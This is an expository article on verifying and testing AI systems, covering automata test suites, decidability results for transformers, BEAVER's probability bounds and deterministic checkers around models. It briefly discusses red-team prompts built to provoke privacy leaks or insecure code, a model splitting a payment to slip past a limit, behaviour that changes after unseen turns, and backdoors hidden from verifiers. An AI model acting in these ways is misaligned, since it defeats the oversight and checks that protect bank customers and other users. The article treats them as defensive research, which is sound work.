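Some methods that use fewer tests lose this benefit. A newer one, the SPYH-method, produces a 3-complete suite for the turnstile with five tests instead of six. The suite includes "coin, push, coin, push" only after an initial push, which is harmless if the turnstile has at most three states. Vaandrager and Melse describe a faulty turnstile with five states, all within one input of the two that A reaches. It goes wrong on "coin, push, coin, push", but an initial push takes it to a different state, from which it passes the same sequence. The five tests therefore miss the fault, while the six-test suite catches it.

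Finding faults that appear only after a long, specific sequence of inputs remains impractical. Moore's example was a combination lock, which does nothing unusual until it receives one particular sequence. If a faulty turnstile opened permanently after a secret sequence of 20 coins and pushes, a tester would have to try about a million sequences.

Vaandrager and Melse acknowledge that how often real faults are shallow enough is an open question. They cite experiments in which Hübner and colleagues planted bugs in a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. The m-complete suites did significantly better than random testing, even on faulty versions outside the fault domain. These results are a good reason to use such suites for small controllers, but outside the fault domain they are evidence only about the planted bugs.

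The proofs behind these methods are so intricate that a mistake could easily go unnoticed. Sachtleben (2024) put his proofs into Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. According to Vaandrager and Melse, his framework establishes m-completeness for five families of test methods, including the SPYH-method and the family to which the W-method belongs. They leave open whether it can be adapted to k-A-completeness. Isabelle can confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to show that a particular turnstile has at most three states.

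### Machines that do several things at once

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to machines that can follow several transitions at once. Its first example is a *non-deterministic* automaton, which reads a word and accepts it if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state. Such an automaton can use four states to accept exactly the words made of the letters a and b whose third letter from the end is a, while an ordinary automaton needs eight.

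The ordinary W-method would need a sequence to reach each of the eight states. Kocsis and colleagues need only four, because combining the sets of states that these reach gives all the others. Their complete suite has 24 words. As the important letter moves further from the end, their suite grows with the square of the distance, whereas the ordinary suite grows exponentially.

The guarantee also differs, because the smaller suite is complete for non-deterministic automata whose states those four sequences can reach in this combined sense. Ordinary automata in that class have at most four states, so a tester who switched to the smaller suite would lose the guarantee for larger ones.

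Their second example is a weighted automaton, in which each transition carries a number. The automaton multiplies the numbers along each path and adds up the products to get its output. These machines are linear, so a few independent measurements determine the rest, much as two points determine a straight line. For a four-state example with whole-number weights, 24 words are again enough.

Both kinds of automaton always give the same answer to the same word, unlike a language model that picks its words at random. The theory also covers probabilistic automata, but only if each test reveals the exact probability of every output. Kocsis and colleagues point out that testers can usually only estimate these probabilities by sampling, and they leave that problem for further work.

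### What would bound the states of a language model?

In principle, the theorem could apply to AI systems. A language model that always chooses the most likely token and runs on hardware that behaves repeatably is a finite-state machine. Peleska (2008) observes in tutorial slides that hardware limits make every system finite-state, but that the maximum number of states is far too large for practical conformance testing.

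For a language model, m is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window (the text the model can read at once) of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^469,897 ways to fill the window. Many of these presumably lead to identical behaviour, but nobody has shown how many, so we can't use this to justify a smaller m. An agent that keeps notes between conversations also has a very large m, because one kilobyte of notes can hold 2^8,192 different values, or about 10^2,466. The size of a W-method suite grows exponentially with the number of extra states, so it would be exponential in numbers like these.

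If the model retains nothing outside its window, its design limits the depth of its states, because every state is at most one window's length from the start. A tester could therefore let A contain only the empty sequence and set k to the length of the window, without guessing. But the resulting suite includes every text that fits in the window, so the testing is exhaustive. An agent with notes, files or a database doesn't have even that limit, since what it does today may depend on something it stored months ago.

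More testing won't establish the missing bound, for the reason Moore gave. Suppose an agent behaves well in 10,000 conversations of up to 50 turns each. An agent that changes its behaviour on turn 51 would have produced the same record.

The W-method also needs a specification that gives the right output for every sequence of inputs, and nobody has one for open-ended conversation. It assumes that the tester can reset the system before each test and that the system responds the same way every time. When Wan and Wang reran the same questions, their models sometimes gave different answers, even with random choice switched off.

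The method is much better suited to the ordinary software around a model. Suppose the bank's assistant can release a balance only by sending a command to a separate program, which stores the three yes/no facts in the bank's rule. An engineer who confirms from the code that the program stores nothing else knows that it has at most eight states. If it also accepts only a few commands, a complete suite could prove that it follows the rule after any sequence of commands, whatever the language model does. But the suite wouldn't show that the model is right to report an approval when a customer writes "I suppose that's fine".

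### Turning a transformer into an automaton

One could try to replace the model with an automaton that has a known number of states, instead of bounding the model's own states. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a way to make this replacement for a transformer with a single attention layer. They hope engineers could then use existing automata-checking tools on language models.

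They first rewrite attention as a calculation that reads the text once from left to right. Since attention is a weighted average, a program can compute it by keeping a running total of the weights and a running average of the tokens' values. The printed formula mistakenly divides by the total weight a second time at the end. For two tokens with values 2 and 4 and weights of 1, it returns 1.5 instead of 3. Dropping the last division fixes this.

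A more awkward problem is that the weights depend on the last token, so the program needs that token before it starts reading. It could avoid this by keeping a separate pair of running figures for each token in the vocabulary, but that would take much more memory.

The second step extracts the automaton from a table of the model's outputs. The table has a row for every beginning of up to θ tokens and a column for every ending of up to θ tokens, where θ is a chosen maximum length. Each entry is the model's output on that beginning followed by that ending. The *rank* of the table is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. It is also the number of states a weighted automaton needs to reproduce the table. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, then compresses the table into an automaton with r states.

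Agarwal and colleagues state that if the rank is exactly r, the automaton matches the calculation on every text of up to θ tokens. If the rank is higher, they bound the error by C times whatever the compression left out. They say C grows polynomially with θ, the vocabulary size and r, but they give no value for it and only sketch the proofs.

A weighted automaton can need more and more states to match even very simple attention as the texts get longer. One example is a layer that gives every token equal weight and outputs the fraction of tokens that are the letter a. On an a followed by i + j copies of b, the output is 1/(1 + i + j). If each row of a table stands for "a followed by i copies of b" and each column for "j copies of b", the outputs form a Hilbert matrix, in which no row is a linear combination of the others. Reproducing the whole table therefore takes at least θ states, and no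 finite weighted automaton matches this layer exactly on texts of every length. An approximate match may need far fewer states, but the result then depends on the size of the error.

Filling in the table also takes a huge amount of computation. With 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or roughly 6 × 10^18 entries. Filling it in means running the model on every text of up to four tokens. Anyone with enough computing power to do that could check the desired property on each of those texts directly and wouldn't need the automaton. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that sampling could reduce the computation, but they haven't yet tried the method on a real transformer.

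They also propose a statistical test for whether a model that can only be sampled is close to a given automaton. The test compares the probabilities that the two assign to each text and adds up the differences. The theorem states that, with high confidence, the test accepts whenever the total is below a threshold ε and rejects whenever it is above. No test can reliably distinguish totals just below ε from totals just above it using a finite sample, so the theorem needs a gap between the totals to accept and the totals to reject.

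A repaired version would still allow rare failures. With ε = 0.01, a model could pass even if almost 0.5% of its outputs were of a kind that the automaton never produces. Even if the automaton were proved never to reveal a balance to the wrong person, the model could still do so nearly once in every 200 conversations.

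## How far does verification reach into language models?

Most tools that verify neural networks expect a fixed number of input values. For such networks, verification is decidable but NP-complete, as Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*. An algorithm can therefore always settle the question, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. A transformer reads texts of any length, which changes which verification problems an algorithm can decide.

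### What an algorithm can decide

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2025) studied whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects each text accepts any text at all. Many verification questions take this form. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a network accepts a configuration file only if a permitted value follows every keyword. The engineer looks for a file that breaks this rule but that the network accepts. If no such file exists, the property holds for every file.

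Their transformers are encoders, which read a whole text and return a single result instead of writing a reply. They proved that the question is undecidable for a class of idealised encoders, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every encoder in the class. The theorem assumes that texts can have any length and that each token carries its exact position number, however large. It also assumes "hard" attention, in which a head gives all its weight to the highest-scoring positions. The heads in ordinary language models use softmax, which gives every token some weight.

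The proof turns tiling puzzles into transformers. A puzzle consists of a finite set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, and a required first and last tile. The player lays one tile in the first row, two in the second, three in the third, and may stop after any complete row. No algorithm can decide for every puzzle whether a solution exists.

A player can write a tiling as a text, row by row, and a transformer can check it. If each row has r tiles, the tile directly below any given tile comes r places later in the text, so an attention head can find it. Other heads find the tiles on either side. For any puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues can build a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the texts that solve it. An algorithm that answered their question for every encoder would therefore solve every tiling puzzle, which no algorithm can do.

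The question becomes decidable if texts have a maximum length, because an algorithm can try them all. It is also decidable for texts of any length if the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Such a network can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a very long text must contain a stretch whose removal wouldn't change the result. If the network accepts any text at all, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the network, so the algorithm only has to check texts up to that length.

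Looking that far still takes too long in the worst case. Sälzer and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard for encoders with fixed-width numbers and arbitrary position information. This means it is at least as difficult as any problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

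These proofs rely on hard attention, and the softmax case was open at the time. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), Sälzer and others have since proved undecidability for softmax attention too, when precision is finite but has no upper limit.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin's own result concerns a simpler transformer. Each position copies information from one other position, the one with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the leftmost or the rightmost. Its only information about position is which tokens come earlier and which come later. They proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two of them accept the same texts. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input.

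The difficulty comes from counting. In their example, a small transformer accepts only texts of this form:

0000a#0001b#0010c# … #1111b#

The digits count up in binary, and rules restrict which letter may follow which. At each #, an attention operation looks back to the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. With four digits, the shortest acceptable text has 16 blocks. With n digits it has 2^n, although the network grows very little as n increases.

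A transformer can also read many such rows in succession and compare each block with the same-numbered block in the previous row. It can therefore check each step of a computation that uses 2^n memory cells. If that computation counts as high as its memory allows, the shortest text the transformer accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is over 4 billion for n = 5 and about 10^308 for n = 10. If accepting a text counts as violating a property, every test on a shorter text passes.

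The same construction affects the W-method, which needs an upper limit on the number of states. A finite automaton can reproduce any transformer of this kind but may need doubly exponentially many states.

| Assumptions about the transformer | Texts | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, exact position numbers, precision that is unlimited or grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Any length | Undecidable |
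| The same | Up to a stated length | Decidable, NP-complete |
| Fixed-width numbers, arbitrary position information | Any length | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Attention to one position at a time, no position information except earlier or later | Any length | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |

### Why a particular model may still be verifiable

These results all concern algorithms that must work for every transformer in a class. For one network and one property, there is a single correct answer, which someone may be able to prove using facts about that network. Satisfiability for ordinary logical formulas is also NP-complete, yet a SAT solver checks the bank's rule immediately.

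The hard cases are also unusual networks that theorists built to check tilings or count to enormous numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters, and they found one easier class. The problem is in NEXPTIME when every attention operation looks only at earlier tokens and ties go to the leftmost, but it is EXPSPACE-complete when ties go to the rightmost. The researchers describe the evidence as mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact constructions.

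A deployed model also has a limited context window, so a violation that first appears in a text of 10^308 symbols can never happen. Only finitely many texts fit in the window, which makes the question decidable in principle, but there are far too many to try.

None of this is evidence that any given language model is easy to verify, and Bergsträßer and colleagues consider transformers "largely out of reach" of existing tools. The theorems do not rule out a verifier that never reports a false property as proved but sometimes returns no answer, as Sälzer and colleagues point out.

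People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as a more general obstacle. In the early 1950s Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The argument resembles the one for Howden's result. If a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks the property, then some other program Q has it. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then does what Q does. The new program has the property exactly when M stops, so an algorithm that decided the property would also decide whether any program stops. If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

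This argument requires programs that can run forever. An encoder always finishes, so undecidability for encoders needed a separate proof. Jiang and colleagues note that transformers that write out intermediate steps, by contrast, are Turing-complete, meaning that with unlimited room for the steps they can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem applies to that idealised class as a whole. It doesn't apply to one fixed network with a bounded context and a capped reply length, because that network always stops and has finitely many inputs. Like Howden's result, the theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs.

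### Verifying a program in place of the network

Another approach is to verify a simpler program that behaves like the network. C-RASP is a small programming language that researchers use to describe what transformers can compute. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Researchers have conjectured that C-RASP can express every task that transformers can learn from short texts and still perform on longer ones. It can express "more a's than b's" but not "an even number of a's", which transformers also fail to learn.

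Jiang and colleagues developed the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs. Their running example is a program that recognises balanced brackets by counting opening and closing brackets. It accepts a text if the closing count never exceeds the opening count and the two are equal at the end. It therefore accepts [[][]] and rejects []][, where the counts are equal at the end but the closing count exceeds the opening count at the third bracket.

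The method translates the program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is a stream of values. A count becomes a running total that increases by 1 at each position where the condition holds. Kind 2, a model checker that uses SMT solvers, then tries to prove that a stated property holds at every position of every possible text. If the property is false, Kind 2 can return a text as a counterexample. For example, the property "whenever the text so far has three closing brackets, it is balanced" fails on ]]].

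Induction allows such a proof to cover texts of every length. Suppose a second program keeps only one number, the opening brackets so far minus the closing ones, and an engineer wants to show that it always agrees with the first program. This number and the difference between the first program's two counts both start at 0. Each new bracket changes both by the same amount, so they stay equal at every position. If the second program accepts whenever its number never goes below 0 and ends at 0, the two programs agree on every text.

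Even deciding whether a C-RASP program accepts any text is undecidable in general, so the method can't always succeed. Jiang and colleagues combined it with a search that generates C-RASP programs from examples. In one experiment, the search looked for a simpler program equivalent to a given one. Whenever Kind 2 found a text on which the two programs gave different results, that text became a new example. With a 300-second limit, this produced a program with a proof of equivalence for 15 of 18 benchmark languages. Balanced brackets took 21 rounds. In a second experiment, the program had to fit a set of examples and satisfy a partial specification, and the method succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages.

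Without verification, the search could produce a faulty program that passed every held-out test. For a language called D₂, it found a program that classified all 200 held-out texts correctly but got two of the 800 training texts wrong.

The search produced these C-RASP programs from examples, without using a trained transformer. Existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for a specific idealised class of transformers. To apply a proof about a C-RASP program to a language model, someone would first have to show that the two behave alike on every relevant text, which is another verification problem.

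### Bounding the replies to one prompt

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model assigns, so the same prompt can lead to many different replies. If the model samples from its full distribution, nearly every possible reply has a probability above zero. A claim that it will never give an unacceptable reply is then usually false, so it makes more sense to ask how likely an acceptable one is. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives proven upper and lower bounds on this probability.

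BEAVER takes a model, one prompt and an oracle, which must be a deterministic program that accepts or rejects finished replies. It records its progress in a *token trie*, a tree in which each branch adds one token to the reply. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model's reply begins with those tokens. The *frontier* is the set of points where the tree currently ends. Some are finished replies that the oracle has checked, and the rest are unresolved.

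At each step BEAVER takes the likeliest unresolved point. If it is a finished reply, the oracle judges it. If it is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds a branch for each. The probabilities on the frontier always add up to 1, which gives two bounds:

lower bound = total probability of the accepted replies

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the rejected replies

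The true probability lies between them, because the unresolved part might turn out to be entirely unacceptable or entirely acceptable.

Suppose a caller who hasn't passed the identity check asks the bank's assistant for a balance, and the oracle rejects any reply that contains an amount of money. To keep the tree small, suppose the model has only three possible first tokens.

| Step | What BEAVER does | Lower bound | Upper bound |
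|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the model on the prompt and gets "Sorry" (0.6), "£250" (0.3) and "Well" (0.1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Runs the model after "Sorry" and finds that the reply always ends there | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Applies the oracle, which accepts "Sorry" | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | Runs the model after "£250" and finds that the reply always ends there | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | Applies the oracle, which rejects "£250" | 0.6 | 0.7 |

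The accepted replies have a total probability of 0.6, the rejected ones 0.3 and the unresolved ones 0.1. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.6 and 0.7, whatever comes after "Well". If the bank requires at least 0.9, it can stop here, because the prompt has already failed. If BEAVER continues and finds that the unresolved 0.1 consists of 0.07 for refusals and 0.03 for replies that give an amount, both bounds become 0.67. BEAVER could also have skipped step 4, since nothing that follows "£250" can make the reply acceptable.

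In practice the user sets a tolerance, such as 0.001, and BEAVER stops when no unfinished reply has a probability above it. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no method that extends one unfinished reply at a time can reach the tolerance with fewer runs of the model. Because a reply's probability can only fall as it gets longer, any such method has to extend every unfinished reply whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

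The evaluation of BEAVER used five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to provoke a violation.

- In the privacy task, the model supplied a person's email address. The oracle rejected any reply containing one of 3,294 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the company's emails.
- In the coding task, the model continued a C or C++ program, and the oracle rejected code that matched a list of insecure patterns.
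- In the toxicity task, the model finished a sentence, and the oracle rejected the reply if a classifier called Detoxify scored any beginning of it at 0.5 or more.

BEAVER certified a prompt as risky if the upper bound was below 0.9 and as safe if the lower bound was at least 0.9. Otherwise the prompt remained undecided. The comparison method sampled whole replies at random and used the exact probability of each distinct reply, so its bounds were also valid. The table shows the combined results for the five models.

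| Task | Risky | Safe | Open | Risky prompts, compared with sampling | Runs of the model, compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 768 | 641 | 91 | About the same | 13 times fewer |
| Coding | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1.2 times as many | 1.5 times fewer |
| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 | 7.6 times as many | 4.4 times fewer |

Sampling did worse mainly because it kept drawing the same likely replies and had to generate each one in full. However, BEAVER's advantage in certifying risky prompts was large only for toxicity, and it left nearly half of the coding prompts undecided. The tolerance limits each unresolved point separately, so thousands of them can add up to a large gap between the bounds. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, the average gap on the coding task was about 0.25 at a tolerance of 0.001. A tolerance of 0.0001 reduced it to about 0.15 but required five times as many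 model runs.

The definition of "safe" is also loose, because a safe prompt may still produce an unacceptable reply up to one time in ten. Replies were limited to 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others, so a violation beyond the limit would not count. Longer replies take more computation to verify, and verifying one prompt in the coding or toxicity task took about two minutes.

The bounds depend on how the model chooses its tokens. In the main experiments, the model sampled from its unmodified probabilities. When Qwen3-4B always took the most likely token instead, the number of risky coding prompts fell from 103 to 85. Repeating a run with identical settings changed 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts, because the software running the model didn't always return the same probabilities. The proof guarantees the bounds only for the probabilities BEAVER receives. To get those probabilities,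 the user needs the model's weights or the developer's cooperation.

For a coverage claim, BEAVER's main limitation is that each proof covers the replies to only one prompt. A prompt that differs by a single word needs a new proof. BEAVER makes one test much more thorough by examining the replies the model could give instead of just the one it gave, but it doesn't show that the tested prompts represent the others. Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts at random to draw statistical conclusions about a larger collection, which is a different kind of claim from a proof.

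The proof also depends on the oracle's classifications. If Detoxify misses an insult, BEAVER counts it as acceptable. In an earlier experiment, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts counted as risky for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201 out of 318.

An oracle can also accept code for the wrong reason. Wadhwa and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For one model, the oracle accepted the draft code in 164 reasoning samples, but BEAVER certified the final answer as risky in 80 of those. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft ended before the insecure line, which the model then added in its answer.

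### Verifying a checker around the model

Engineers can avoid the model's complexity by verifying a small program that controls its actions, like the one that releases the bank's balances. The model proposes an action, such as a payment, and a deterministic checker either permits or refuses it. The engineer proves that

for every proposed action u and every recorded state s: if the checker permits u in state s, then u obeys the rule in state s.

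Because this statement doesn't refer to the model, the proof holds for every output of every model, including responses to attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It remains valid if the bank replaces the model.

Suppose the bank lets its assistant pay out up to £500 a day from a customer's account. The checker stores the day's total, which starts at zero. It permits a payment only if the amount is positive and would not take the total above £500, and then adds the payment to the total. No permitted payment can take the total over the limit, so by induction it never goes over, whatever payments the model proposes. If the model splits a £2,000 payment into twenty payments of £100, only the first five go through. The amount must be positive because a payment of −£300 would lower the total and make room for more.

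The guarantee fails if the model can bypass the checker and reach the payment system, or if the stored total is wrong. It also offers no protection once the weights are public, since anyone can then run the model without the checker. Wadhwa and colleagues raise the same problem about filters on open-weight models.

Even when the checker works perfectly, the proof covers only the stated rule. This checker would permit a £400 payment to a fraudster, because the rule limits only the amount. The bank could add a list of approved recipients and prove that the checker enforces it. A rule against misleading financial advice would be much harder to add, because a small deterministic program can't reliably tell whether advice is misleading.

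## What can propositional and first-order logic say about an AI system?

The £500 limit was easy to prove partly because an engineer could write it as a short formula. Other requirements may need a formula too large for any solver, or the engineer's chosen logic may be unable to express them. Even when the formula is short, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether it is true. A rule against misleading advice has a more basic problem because nobody has defined "misleading".

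### Propositional logic

Propositional logic has true/false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". The bank's rule about balances is a propositional formula, and so is this policy about replies:

(q ∧ ¬a) → ¬m

Here q means that the customer asked for a balance, a means that the customer passed the identity check, and m means that the reply contains an amount of money. The arrow means "if … then", so a reply breaks the policy only when q and m are true and a is false.

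Any property of a system with finitely many inputs and outputs can be written as a propositional formula. An engineer could list every acceptable combination of input and output bits and join the combinations with "or". The difficulty is the size of that formula, although the prompt itself takes relatively few variables to encode. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 16 true/false variables can identify a token, because 2^16 = 65,536. A 20-token prompt therefore needs 320 variables, and SAT solvers routinely handle far more.

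Most of the formula describes how the network turns those 320 bits into an output. Suppose a network has 7 billion weights and calculates with 8-bit whole numbers. A standard circuit for multiplying two such numbers has over 300 logic gates, and the network performs about 7 billion multiplications per token. Twenty tokens therefore need roughly 40 trillion gates before any simplification, and each gate typically adds a variable to the formula.

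Simpler arithmetic makes the formula smaller. In a fully binarised network, every weight and signal is either 1 or −1, so a single logic gate can multiply a weight by a signal. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that SAT solvers can check the robustness of some binarised networks, meaning whether the output stays the same when the input changes slightly.

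The variable m needs a formula too. Suppose a reply "contains an amount" if a pound sign comes directly before a digit. Let pᵢ mean that character i is a pound sign and dᵢ that it is a digit. For a reply of 100 characters, m is

(p₁ ∧ d₂) ∨ (p₂ ∧ d₃) ∨ … ∨ (p₉₉ ∧ d₁₀₀).

A reply of 101 characters needs a different formula.

### Adding quantifiers

First-order logic adds variables that stand for objects, relations between those objects, and two quantifiers: ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). If i stands for a position in the reply, one formula covers replies of every length:

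∃i (Pound(i) ∧ Digit(i + 1)).

An engineer can also state that a supervisor approved every payment before it went out:

∀p (Payment(p) → ∃s (Approval(s) ∧ For(s, p) ∧ Before(s, p))).

For one log with 1,000 entries, the engineer could replace ∀ with a long "and" and ∃ with a long "or". The resulting propositional formula would cover a million pairs of entries. Quantifiers add expressive power when a single formula has to cover logs of every size, or when the variables range over infinitely many objects, such as the real numbers.

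### What has no first-order formula

First-order logic can't express some simple properties, such as *parity*, which is whether a log has an even or odd number of entries. You can write a formula for "exactly two entries" or "exactly four entries", but no single formula is true of all finite logs with an even number of entries and no others.

The proof uses a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, on two structures, which are sets of objects with some relations between them. In each round, Spoiler picks an object in either structure and Duplicator picks one in the other. Duplicator wins if, at the end, the objects picked in one structure are related to each other in the same way as their partners in the other. If Duplicator can always win a game of k rounds, every sentence whose quantifiers are nested at most k deep has the same truth value in both structures. Roughly, each nested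 quantifier lets a formula refer to one more object, just as each round adds one more object from each structure to the comparison.

Suppose one log has k entries, another has k + 1, and the only relation is whether two entries are the same. Duplicator can always win k rounds by picking a new entry whenever Spoiler does and repeating the matching entry whenever Spoiler repeats one. So no sentence of depth k distinguishes the two logs, although exactly one has an even number of entries. Since this works for every k, no first-order sentence is true of exactly the logs with an even number of entries. Ordering the entries doesn't make parity expressible either. For example, no sentence of depth 3 distinguishes a line of seven entries from a line of eight.

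First-order logic can't express *reachability* either. Suppose the bank's assistant can hand tasks to other agents, and the bank wants to ensure that no chain of handovers leads from the customer chat to the payment system. An engineer can write a first-order formula that rules out chains of one, two or three handovers, but no such formula rules out chains of every length.

We can see why by comparing a large ring of agents, in which each can hand tasks only to the next, with two separate rings of half the size. Every agent can reach every other in the single ring, but in the two rings an agent can reach only those in its own ring. If the rings are large enough for the number of rounds, Duplicator can match every short distance exactly and answer every long distance with another long one, so Spoiler runs out of rounds before finding a difference.

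Both proofs concern a single formula that must work for structures of every finite size. But if the bank never has more than 50 agents, a long formula covering chains of up to 49 handovers is exact.

### What no algorithm can decide

Even if a requirement can be written as a formula, there may be no algorithm that can always tell whether the formula is true. Whether one exists depends on what the variables stand for.

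| Question about a first-order sentence | Can one algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is it true in a given finite structure? | Yes |
| Is it true in at least one finite structure? | No |
| Is it true of the whole numbers, with addition and multiplication? | No |
| Is it true of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication? | Yes |
| Is it true of the real numbers, with the exponential function as well? | Yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds; otherwise unknown |

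Checking a given log against a policy is straightforward because a program can try every entry. The bank may also want to know whether its policies contradict each other, or whether some finite log could satisfy them all. A program could search for such a log by trying logs of one entry, then two, and so on. It would eventually find one if one existed, but otherwise it would never stop.

Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether some finite structure satisfies it. For any computer program, we can write a sentence that describes a complete record of its run, in which the first line is the starting state, each later line follows from the one before, and the last line is a halt. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that decided the question for every sentence would also solve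 Turing's halting problem.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule out algorithms for restricted kinds of policy. For example, if every ∃ comes before every ∀ and the policy uses no functions, an algorithm only has to check structures up to a known size. The payment rule above doesn't qualify, because its ∃ comes after its ∀.

Statements about the real numbers are easier to decide than statements about the whole numbers. Alfred Tarski found a method that removes the quantifiers from any formula about the reals that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. For example, ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) is true exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer contains x. Repeating this step leaves a calculation with known numbers.

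Tarski's method covers networks made of *ReLU* neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, write F for the function that the network computes. Robustness around a particular input a is then

∀x (d(x, a) < ε → |F(x) − F(a)| < δ),

where d is a distance, ε limits how far the input may move and δ limits how far the output may move. An algorithm can decide this formula for any ReLU network, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784.

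Softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, uses the exponential function:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

Tarski's method doesn't cover the exponential function, which softmax uses. In the 1990s, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that first-order truth over the reals with the exponential function is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim about the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. If a classifier uses softmax only as its last step, an engineer checking which class scores highest can leave it out, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. A transformer also uses softmax inside its attention layers, where leaving it out would change the result.

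In practice, rounding matters more than this gap in the theory. A computer stores each number in a limited number of bits, so a network with a fixed number of inputs has finitely many cases. But a proof about real numbers may not hold for the rounded ones. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds violations of "proved" properties in the rounded network, and networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding.

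VNN-LIB is the standard format for writing queries for neural network verifiers. Its second version, described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), requires an engineer who wants a proof over the real numbers to declare the type "real". By doing so, the engineer accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

### Asking questions about the weights

The robustness formula treats the network as a black box because it refers only to the function F. Grohe and colleagues also study formulas about the network's graph, in which variables stand for neurons and each connection has a weight. An engineer can use these formulas to ask which neurons could be removed without much effect on the output, a question that no formula about F can express.

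Plain first-order logic over this graph can't express the network's computation. A neuron may add up signals from any number of other neurons, but a formula of fixed length can add only a fixed number of terms. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, gives a related example in which no first-order formula can express that the weights coming into a neuron have the same total as the weights going out. If every weight is 1, the formula would have to compare the number of incoming and outgoing connections, and a game like the one for parity shows that this is impossible.

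The logic *FO(SUM)* adds a summation sign. For a network with one input, val, and one hidden layer, the output is

b(out) + Σ w(x, out) · ReLU(w(in, x) · val + b(x)),

where the sum runs over all hidden neurons x, w gives the weight of a connection and b(x) is a constant that neuron x adds. For instance, three hidden neurons can compute

ReLU(val) − 2 · ReLU(val − 1) + ReLU(val − 2).

An input of 1.5 gives 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5. The function rises from 0 at val = 0 to 1 at val = 1, falls back to 0 at val = 2, and stays at 0 everywhere else.

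FO(SUM) can also express the area under the tent. The slope changes only at breakpoints, and each hidden neuron x has one at −b(x)/w(in, x), which here gives 0, 1 and 2. The line is straight between neighbouring breakpoints, so the area of each piece is its width times the average of the heights at its ends. The two pieces have an area of ½ each, so the total is 1. The same formula works for any number of hidden neurons because it sums over all pairs of neighbouring breakpoints.

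A formula for a network with two hidden layers needs one sum inside another, so the engineer has to know the depth before writing it. For any fixed depth and number of inputs, Grohe and colleagues proved that FO(SUM) can express every first-order question about F that uses only linear arithmetic. This includes robustness if distance can be defined with linear arithmetic. The result holds even though x in the robustness formula ranges over infinitely many inputs, while variables in FO(SUM) range only over neurons. The proof divides the inputs into finitely many cells on which the network is linear and identifies each cell by a list of neurons, much as pairs of neurons identify the pieces of the tent.

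FO(SUM) closely resembles SQL, the usual language for querying databases, and Grohe and colleagues paraphrase their theorem as "SQL can verify neural networks". For a fixed formula, the computation takes polynomial time in the size of the network. However, a network with a different depth or number of inputs needs a different formula, and the polynomial can be much larger, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a fast check for a large image classifier.

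FO(SUM) loses nearly all of this power if one formula has to work at every depth. A sentence is *model-agnostic* if it has the same truth value for any two networks that compute the same function. Grohe and colleagues proved that any FO(SUM) sentence that is model-agnostic over networks of every depth is either true of all of them or false of all of them. So no single FO(SUM) sentence can express even "the output is 0 when the input is 0" for networks of every depth.

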